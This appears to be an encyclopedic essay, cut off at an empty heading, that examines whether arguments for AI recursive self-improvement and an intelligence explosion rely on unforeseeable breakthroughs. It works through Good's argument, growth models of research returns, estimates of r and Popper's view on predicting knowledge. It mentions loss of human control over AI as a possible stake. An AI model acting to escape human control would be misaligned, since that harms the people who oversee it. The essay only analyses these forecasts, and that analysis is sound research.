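# Unknown future breakthroughs in arguments about AI self-improvement

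## The self-improvement argument and the objection from undiscovered ideas

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. If this process speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability, the result is called an intelligence explosion. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s that this could happen, and several of the largest AI companies now explicitly aim to automate AI research.

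Most of these arguments rely at some point on discoveries that nobody has made or can describe, such as a better basic design for a learning system. Critics object that this leaves a necessary step in the argument unsupported. Defenders answer that people can expect discoveries without being able to describe them, and some add that ignorance about the future is itself a reason for caution. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about what it is reasonable to believe when the future depends on ideas no one has had yet.

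### Good's argument of 1965

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, Good added, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

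The argument relies on a chain of AI systems that Good left implicit and Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. This chain alone does not guarantee an explosion, because every system could build a better successor while the gains shrank at each step. Ord counts a process as recursive self-improvement even if its gains quickly fizzle out. An explosion requires gains that come quickly and are sustained from one system to the next. It also requires that better designs exist and that people or machines find them.

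Good acknowledged that much remained to be discovered. He wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine. Machines would design the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He gave only a rough sketch of a design, and parts of it have held up better than others. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, which is close to what developers later built, but he also suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters. He thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Missing that date weakens his forecast of the first machine but not his claim about what would follow it.

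### The present form of the loop

Good's argument started from a machine already far more capable than people, while current versions start from systems that do part of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by people at universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how this could lead to self-improvement. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems that enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

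They focus on software because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They also acknowledge that returns to research diminish, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. They conclude that "preliminary" and sometimes mixed evidence suggests the self-improvement loop could overcome these obstacles.

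Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends partly on how people define it. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some companies count any contribution of AI to improving models, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that the broader kind has gone on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Fully autonomous improvement has not happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude's share of its model research and development at 26% in September 2026, counting work in which Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

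### Three versions of the argument

Chan and colleagues include "novel paradigms in AI" among the software advances that could feed the loop, alongside more efficient training, better data and better-run research. These are very different kinds of discovery. An incremental improvement refines or combines known methods. A breakthrough opens a line of progress that more work on existing methods would not have reached. A paradigm is a family of methods that share a basic design, such as today's large neural networks, which developers train on data and then with reinforcement learning. The self-improvement argument has three versions, which differ in whether the loop needs incremental improvements, breakthroughs or a new paradigm.

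**The incremental version** requires only further improvements of the familiar sort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this argument. It acknowledges that AI has had a few "eureka" moments, among them the Transformer, the network architecture that all current frontier models use. But such ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Machines can increasingly do that work. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) concludes that AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. He concedes that uncreative systems would improve themselves more slowly than creative ones. Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic piece, so the two are close to a single source, and that source has a commercial interest in the answer.

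On **the steady-flow version**, each round of self-improvement needs new ideas because the easy ones run out. The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back: the first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier. He argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that improving AI will probably follow the same pattern. A larger workforce would then help only if it could keep finding harder ideas. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that adding more AI agents would be enough. Agents can divide up routine work such as tuning and scaling experiments, but the paper's model assumes that insight is serial, with each step waiting on the last, so extra agents do not speed it up. Faster thinking would still help, since a system that reasons a hundred times faster than a person could get through a year of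 such steps in under four days. Research groups that try many unrelated ideas at once are an obvious challenge to the assumption that insight is serial.

In **the new-paradigm version**, AI self-improvement depends on one or more large discoveries. Anthropic also describes this possibility, in a scenario where the present trend stalls. More computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress would then require a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the Transformer. (A replacement might still be a large trained network, which would make it a breakthrough within the present paradigm.) Anthropic thinks the stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve.

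Researchers disagree about which version describes their field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a feasible path through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. The split did not follow affiliation perfectly. One professor described automated AI research as a "humongous search" through the settings that affect a model, and saw no obstacle to it. A doctoral student argued that paradigm-shifting ideas are different, partly because nobody can identify them in advance. The sample was small and not random (the team invited 182 people), and the interviews predate most of the automation that companies reported in 2026. Interviewees also described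 pressures on both groups, since company researchers answer to investors and academics risk looking like cranks if they take an intelligence explosion seriously.

### The objection in numbered steps

The objection from undiscovered ideas has circulated for years, often informally. In a typical version, the forum essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that as intelligence rises, improving it further takes more resources, and the distance to "some unknown unknown that could enable another quantum leap" grows. The full argument has three premises and two conclusions.

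1. The self-improvement loop requires discoveries that nobody has yet made.
2. Nobody can foresee discoveries that nobody can describe.
3. Nobody has shown that AI systems can make such discoveries.
4. So confidence in an intelligence explosion should be low.
5. So there is little reason to act on the possibility now.

The importance of premise 1 depends on which version of the self-improvement argument it is used against. It barely weakens the incremental version, because the missing discoveries are next year's efficiency gains, and researchers find gains of that kind all the time. It applies to the steady-flow version again in each cycle of the loop. It is decisive if the loop needs a new paradigm.

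Premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can foresee the content of an idea that nobody can describe, which is close to a truism. But the objection depends on a separate claim, that nobody can foresee that some idea will be found to do a given job.

Premise 3 is a claim about evidence, and such claims go out of date quickly in this field. In May 2026, Clark wrote of his sense that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", and in a reply to a reader on his newsletter, Import AI, he called the evidence on paradigm-shifting insights thin. Thickstun told Fortune in September that past attempts to have models improve other models had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and fears the outcome, replied in the same article that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps.

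The word "low" in step 4 is also ambiguous. A person with low confidence in an explosion may think it has a one-in-fifty chance, or she may decline to be confident either way and put the chance somewhere in the middle because she has no better estimate. Ignorance about future discoveries leads fairly naturally to the second attitude. To reach the first, the critic needs a further reason to think that the discoveries will probably not come.

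### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Premises 1 and 2 cover two kinds of ignorance. A known unknown is a question that people can state but cannot answer. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to far superhuman ability, raises the question of whether recursive self-improvement will continue or stall fairly soon, perhaps because methods of feedback and evaluation cannot keep up. Nobody knows, but the question is clear enough to investigate. The paper proposes that researchers look for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that predict later progress from early progress.

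An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has thought to list. Examples are hard to give, because describing such a possibility lists it. A forecaster can at most allow for unknown unknowns without specifying them, as Anthropic does in its stalled-trend scenario. Anthropic lists shortages of energy and chips, supply shocks and a limit on what models can learn from scaling, then acknowledges that there may be some other barrier it is not anticipating.

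Much of what critics call unforeseeable lies between these cases. Whether there is a better architecture than the Transformer is a known unknown, although nobody can describe one. Other discoveries might answer questions that nobody has asked. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) response to an AI researcher who rejects the idea of an explosion, gives an extreme example. People in 2017 could solve problems by methods that people in 1517 would not have recognised as solutions even after hearing them described, because the methods depend on laws that nobody then knew. MIRI uses the example to suggest how much a more capable mind might do, but a critic could use it to show that we can say little about this in advance.

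Field and colleagues allowed for this deeper ignorance by sorting their interviews on a scale from "clear path" through "major obstacles" to "unknown unknowns". They put no researcher in the last category. That is weak evidence that there are no unforeseen obstacles, because people asked what stands in the way tend to name the obstacles they already know about.

### From low confidence to inaction

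Step 5 does not follow from step 4. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect, and they are right to, because the loss would be large and the premium is small. The point takes one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of an intelligence explosion, *L* the loss if one arrives and nobody has prepared, *f* the share of that loss which action now would prevent, and *C* the cost of the action. On the simplest reckoning, acting is worthwhile when

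*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*.

Step 4 concerns only *p*. If, for illustration, *p* is 2% and action would prevent 5% of the loss, the product is one in a thousand, so action is worthwhile whenever the loss is more than a thousand times the cost. The critic needs another premise to reach step 5, roughly that *the loss that action could prevent is too small, compared with what the action costs, to make up for the low probability*. The forum essay's title makes a stronger claim, because "low priority" is a ranking, which depends on what else people could do with the same money and effort.

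Chan and colleagues hold the opposite premise. They grant that much remains uncertain but argue that the high stakes, including loss of human control over AI, warrant serious attention anyway. They also argue for acting early, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build and would come too late if work began only after the capabilities had arrived. But high stakes alone do not settle the matter either, because the left side of the inequality stays small if *p* is very small or if nothing done today would help. The size of *L* also needs its own defence, since a rapid increase in AI ability is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, maintain that each link between an AI capability and a permanent disaster requires a separate argument.

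The cost, *C*, varies just as much. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, which would cost fairly little, and prepare ways to pause particular research workloads, which could cost a great deal to use. A probability high enough to justify the reporting may be far too low to justify a pause. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that fixed limits set today might look silly in hindsight and do harm by blocking useful progress. That objection is about *C*, so someone who thinks an explosion quite likely could accept it.

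### Three complaints that sound alike

"You are assuming discoveries that nobody has made" can express at least three criticisms.

The objection from undiscovered ideas may mean that the self-improvement argument has a gap. AI systems have improved greatly at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer automatically, but the writer Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), denies that this shows progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. The technical survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) finds a similar gap at a later step, since sustained acceleration does not follow even if AI systems become better at improving AI over a few generations. Both points are fair, but neither makes an intelligence explosion unlikely, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Defenders can answer by supplying the missing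 evidence. One reader of the forum post *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* thought that they often could, saying that plenty of evidence existed on questions about which its author showed "fake ignorance".

Thorstad makes a stronger complaint, that the conclusion is improbable. He calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, before the specific evidence is considered. He argues that people should give it little credence until its defenders produce strong evidence, and that the leading philosophical defences have not done so. This is the complaint that supports step 4 in its stronger sense. However, Thorstad is arguing against sustained, accelerating growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for something less demanding, the compression of years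 of AI progress into months or less. A reader could accept Thorstad's whole case and still think that fairly likely.

The remaining objection is that nobody could refute the argument. Whatever obstacle a critic names, a defender can reply that a smarter machine will find a way around it, and Good seems to make this reply easier by refusing to guess at the machines' principles. This objection is to how people defend the claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the objection that an explosion is improbable, because a critic who cites falling research productivity as evidence against an explosion has already granted that evidence can count against it.

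## Whether the loop needs a breakthrough

Premise 1 of the objection is that the self-improvement loop requires discoveries nobody has yet made. Taken literally, this is true of any forecast that a technology will improve. Economists make such forecasts without specifying the discoveries. They measure how much improvement a given amount of research has produced in the past and assume that future research will be similarly productive.

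Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so that the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in six weeks, and if each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes less time than the last.

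The argument doesn't require knowing what the papers are about. A growth theorist can therefore grant premise 1 and still make the argument, which now depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. People can try to measure that rate, but relying on the average assumes that the future will resemble the period it was calculated from.

### The threshold

The two cases differ in their returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *A* is the software's efficiency, starting at 1, then the cumulative research needed to reach *A* is *A*^(1/*r*) times the starting amount. With *r* = 2, for instance, making the software four times as efficient requires doubling cumulative research.

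Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many researchers, so the research done each month is proportional to *A*. In suitable units, total research grows at rate *A*. Differentiating *A*^(1/*r*) with respect to time and setting the result equal to *A* gives

(1/*r*) × *A*^(1/*r* − 1) × d*A*/d*t* = *A*,

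and rearranging gives

d*A*/d*t* = *r* × *A*^(2 − 1/*r*).

Dividing this by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *r* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*). If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, it stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, it falls.

Doubling times show the same result. Each doubling of the software's efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it lasts 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, then with *r* = 1.2 the sixth takes about 6.7 months, and the software is 64 times as efficient after about four and a half years. With *r* = 0.7, the sixth doubling takes about 53 months, and the same improvement takes more than 14 years.

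Ideas can therefore get harder to find without stopping the loop. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet Davidson has estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, which is an *r* of about 7, far above the threshold. The chip industry had to hire its extra researchers, whereas in the self-improvement loop the better software would supply them.

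Ord separates two penalties that the single number *r* runs together. One is the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. The other is that researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so twice as many of them get less than twice as much done. Progress accelerates if the gain from extra researchers, after duplication, outweighs the growing difficulty. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the exponent on *A*. His threshold is 1 as well, though his number is a different one: an *r* of 1.2 here is about 1.17 in his notation.)

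### Estimates of r

Fully automated research does not exist yet, so nobody can measure its *r*. Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research, comparing the growth in software efficiency with the growth in the effort behind it. Their best data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. For programs that recognise images, Epoch used the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort and obtained a median *r* of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

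Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. The figures cover efficiency gains in training, so they leave out new abilities and what developers add after training, such as fine-tuning and the software around a model. Eth and Davidson think each omission might double *r*, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and they assume researchers in the loop would not. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software loop accelerates on its own at about 50%. The two estimates agree partly because they use much of the same Epoch data.

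These ranges include values above and below the threshold, and the adjustments change *r* by more than the gap between an explosion and a fizzle. The adjustment for computing power matters most, and the evidence on it is poor. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to find out whether extra thinking can replace experiments. They fitted two models, and research labour could readily replace computing power in one but not in the other.

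Researchers can get more out of a fixed supply of computers. More efficient software lets them run each experiment with less computing power, and Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from trials that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But earlier researchers may have found easy gains at each new scale of hardware because nobody had worked at that scale before, and those gains would run out if the hardware stopped growing. Hardware would probably keep growing, and Forethought thinks that loops which also include chip design and production are more likely to accelerate, although they involve slower physical work.

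Progress would still be fast below the threshold, at least at first. If automated researchers began by doubling software efficiency in a month, even with *r* = 0.7 they would improve it about thirtyfold within a year. That might count as an intelligence explosion under the definition Chan and colleagues use (years of progress compressed into months), even though progress would be slowing the whole time.

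### How strong the loop is today

The condition *r* > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Today people still do much of it, and doubling software efficiency increases research effort by far less than double. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies three quantities: the returns to research, the extra capability that more efficient software produces, and the extra research effort that more capable AI produces. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

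They take the returns to research to be about 1, since software efficiency has roughly tripled each year while researchers and experimental computing power have also grown about threefold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Making the software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to that score. So if each point raised research productivity by about 15%, 6.5 points would multiply it by roughly 2.7, which would be just enough for the loop to sustain itself.

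The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had made them about four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, in which case the true gain per point is even lower. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

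Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discussed the model in a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say the model's most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. An acceleration might fizzle out for lack of data, computing power or experiments, or because AI improves only at research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

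Naam (2026), a technologist and novelist who is usually optimistic about new technology, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam refers to the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On Cunningham's formula, that would mean AI has multiplied research productivity by only about 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025. This range is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times, and self-reports may overstate the gains.

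Other inputs could put the loop above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. If research effort still triples each year, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the reported 9%. But research effort may be growing much faster, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The available data are consistent with a loop comfortably below the threshold or slightly above it.

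Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are needed. He also says he is open to breakthroughs that could change his conclusion. Because he argues from the measured strength of the loop, an unexpected breakthrough is one of the things that could prove him wrong. Undiscovered ideas usually play the opposite role in this debate, where critics who rely on premise 1 treat the lack of a known breakthrough as a reason to doubt the explosion.

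Fast progress alone would not settle whether the loop needs a breakthrough. According to Salvaggio, METR has since estimated that Anthropic's test scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, mostly because of AI assistance. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why such a speed-up can occur whether or not the loop has become self-amplifying. More money, computers and people can produce rapid growth even if each AI-made gain leads to a smaller one in the next cycle. A loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first be too slow to notice.

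### How long each round takes

Taken literally, the equation with *r* = 1.2 implies that the software becomes infinitely efficient in a little over nine years, because each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last and infinitely many of them fit into that period. Nobody expects this to happen, and Ord identifies one reason it would not, which would apply well before any limit on intelligence did.

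A better system has to be built before it can do any research, but in the equation improvement is continuous, and every gain in efficiency feeds back into research at once. Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds can occur in a finite time, so capability cannot become infinite in that time, however much each round adds. It can still grow faster than any exponential. Ord argues that this finite but accelerating growth is the default, whereas in earlier models all such acceleration led to infinity.

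Some rounds of AI self-improvement take much longer than others. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds. Developing a better method of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from data, takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest rounds improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of useful changes if the rest stayed fixed.

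Developers could shorten training runs to some extent without a new paradigm. Eth and Davidson imagine researchers making training 30 times as efficient. The researchers could use a factor of three to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model. If they did the same in each generation, the runs would keep getting shorter. Ord expects the runs to reach a minimum length eventually, after which AI would improve at a fast but steady exponential rate before levelling off. That minimum may depend on whether someone finds a way to improve models without long training runs, which could well be a breakthrough.

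Ord also argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude growth towards infinity, because that depends on how the returns behave over the whole future course of the process. He still counts a value above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion and a value below it as limited evidence against one. He notes that even a fixed tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

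### The breakthroughs inside the average

Past breakthroughs helped to produce the data behind the estimates of *r*, so the estimates don't show that the loop can do without breakthroughs, even though none appears in the equation. Epoch found that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a period that includes the introduction of the Transformer in 2017. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that ideas of similar importance will keep arriving at about the same rate for a given amount of effort.

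*From AGI to ASI* offers some support for the incremental version of the argument. It attributes long-run efficiency gains mostly to the accumulation of many small changes, and less to a few advances like the Transformer. This makes the average rate of gain more trustworthy, because a total built from many small contributions is steadier than one that depends on rare large ones. But it does not quite settle whether the loop needs a breakthrough. Many of the small changes since 2017 were improvements to the Transformer, and those gains would not have been available without it. Adding up the efficiency gained from each change counts a breakthrough's immediate effect but omits the later improvements it made possible.

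People supplied nearly all the research effort measured in the historical estimates of *r*, from routine tuning to the occasional new architecture. Applying the same *r* to AI makes a less visible assumption, that a unit of AI effort is equivalent to a unit of human effort, even for producing rare ideas. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption openly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity so that they can use data on people to predict what AI will do. If AI systems were excellent at tuning and poor at new architectures, the returns to their work would start near the historical value and then fall below it.

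Cunningham and colleagues also consider a case in which training has two necessary parts that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computing to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as with new architectures. A critic could restate premise 1 as the claim that the loop needs a breakthrough because the part AI cannot improve will come to account for most of the computing.

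The size of the computers may matter too. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham's group discuss, found that improvements in pretraining algorithms were worth about 1.5 times a year at small scale but 2.5 times a year at the scale of frontier models. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless without a larger computer to run it on. Automated researchers could then make many real discoveries and see little result until new data centres opened. A shortage of hardware would have caused that stall, so it wouldn't be evidence that the loop had lacked a breakthrough.

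### A paradigm with a ceiling

Any paradigm probably has a best possible version. Ord lists this among several limits on self-improvement and notes that even an optimal neural network might be far less intelligent than the best system the same amount of computing could support. As the software approached such a limit, *r* would have to fall, because each further improvement would take more research.

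We can add this effect to the worked example by assuming that the present paradigm cannot take software beyond 100 times its starting efficiency. The growth equation is then multiplied by (1 − *A*/100), which is close to 1 at the beginning and reaches zero at the ceiling. Burtsev uses a more general version of this factor. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7, no ceiling | *r* = 1.2, no ceiling | *r* = 1.2, ceiling at 100 |
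|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Second | 16.2 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Third | 21.7 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Sixth | 53.0 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| Seventh | 71.3 | 6.0 | never |

During the first two doublings, the processes with and without a ceiling differ by only a week or so, far less than anyone could detect with present measurements. Someone who estimated *r* at that point would correctly find that progress was accelerating but wrongly expect the acceleration to continue. By the sixth doubling, progress is slower than at the start, and a seventh is impossible because it would take the software past the ceiling.

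If a new paradigm with a ceiling of 10,000 arrives when the software is 64 times as efficient as it was at the start, and nothing else changes, the seventh doubling takes about six months. In this model, the loop can complete six doublings without a breakthrough, but not a seventh. Whether premise 1 is true therefore depends on how far people expect the loop to go. A ceiling of 100 leaves room for a great deal of change, and someone worried about the next few years might not care what happens afterwards. But that ceiling would block the kind of explosion Good described if his ultraintelligent machine lies above it.

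Burtsev concludes something similar from his own model, that self-amplification within one paradigm can be strong but temporary, and that a major scientific or architectural advance can extend it. He chose the position of his ceiling for convenience, and the figure of 100 here is equally arbitrary. Eth and Davidson doubt that the real limit lies just above the first systems able to automate AI research. Evolution has produced nothing cleverer than humans, but there is no sign that they are the cleverest creatures possible. Developers will also probably train those first systems with far more computation than a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for more efficient learning. But this argument is about what some method could achieve, and it leaves open whether present methods could, so it does little to show that the loop could get that far without a new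 paradigm.

### The view that something is missing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence. They may not all think a new paradigm is necessary, because scaling up is only one part of what developers do. A respondent could expect bigger models to fall short and still expect a long series of refinements to succeed. The survey also took place before AI systems started to produce major results in mathematics.

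Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds the stronger view. He has argued for years that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn an internal model of how the world works, from sources such as video, and use it to plan. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues this approach. His alternative would still use large trained networks, so it might count as a breakthrough within the present paradigm.

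The most common reason for thinking that current AI is missing something is how it learns. People learn new tasks from a few examples and keep learning throughout their working lives, while a model learns mostly during training and from vastly more data. Ord notes that performance may also level off on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check, and even unlimited computing power might not get current designs past that point. *From AGI to ASI*, which treats a paradigm change as one of four routes to superintelligence, allows that the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

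Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI agents will be good at improving scores on tests of AI research but remain worse at "major breakthroughs that enable models to learn efficiently in new environments". This weakness may not block the loop, because they add that an advanced but narrow system might stumble on a method for such learning while trying to raise its scores. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes a similar position in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030.

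### Why a missing paradigm might mean a more sudden jump

People usually cite Premise 1 as a reason for doubt. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and the neuroscience of learning, accepts it but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that superintelligence will come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI, not from large language models. Nobody has worked out how to build this kind of AI. Once somebody does, he expects that it will take very little further research to get from an early version that looks irrelevant to one that is far more capable than people.

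Byrnes argues that language models became useful early, and then gradually more so, because they learn by imitating an enormous amount of human writing. Even a model with a shallow grasp of a subject can produce helpful text about it. A system that had to work things out for itself would do little of interest until its way of learning worked well, and by then, Byrnes thinks, it would be close to superintelligence. The brain is evidence that such a system could run on modest hardware. If so, the data centres that companies are building for present models could run a great many copies almost immediately.

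This is a coherent possibility, but it depends on detailed claims about a method that nobody has seen. The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but it is weaker evidence that a first artificial version would need little refinement. Getting from the first Transformer to today's models took years of engineering. Byrnes can answer that much of this effort went into scale and data, which his kind of system would need less. The broader record of computing gives little guidance either way. When Eth and Davidson asked how quickly software might improve after a shift to a very different type of AI, they used a study of all kinds of algorithms on large problems. Almost half of the algorithm families in the study had barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter had improved so quickly that each doubling in efficiency took less than a year on average.

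Byrnes's argument also makes the measurements less useful. If the discoveries that matter lie outside the present paradigm, then *r* for language models is a poor guide to the method that replaces them, and a finding that today's loop is 5 or 10 times too weak offers little reassurance. A critic who relies on premise 1 in its strongest form can't draw that reassurance from the finding either. The remaining questions are then when the new method will arrive and how fast it will improve after that.

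## Whether a discovery can be predicted before it is made

Premise 2 of the objection is that nobody can foresee discoveries that nobody can describe. The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument for a claim like this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). With Marx in mind, he attacked historicism, his term for the belief that people can find laws of history and use them to work out what must happen next. He thought he could refute it by logic alone, because history depends partly on knowledge that nobody has yet.

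### Popper's five steps

Popper summarised his refutation in the book's preface, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. It goes roughly like this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
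4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that would serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

The first step is hard to dispute. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the farming of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

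The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper reasoned that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today some of what they will know tomorrow, because anyone who could predict it in full would already have it. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. He said he had a proof, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. That proof does not rule out an outsider predicting how long somebody else will take to get a result.

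Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible. Economists, for example, can predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. His argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects them, but it would clearly affect an intelligence explosion.

*Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, objects that the second step is true only because of how Popper uses words. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later but don't have now, then nobody can have it now by definition. Similarly, students can't know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. If someone successfully predicts a later scientific result, that result no longer counts as future knowledge. The article accepts that discoveries will probably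 continue to surprise people, but treats this as a sensible guess from experience rather than a truth of logic.

### The wheel and the heavy stone

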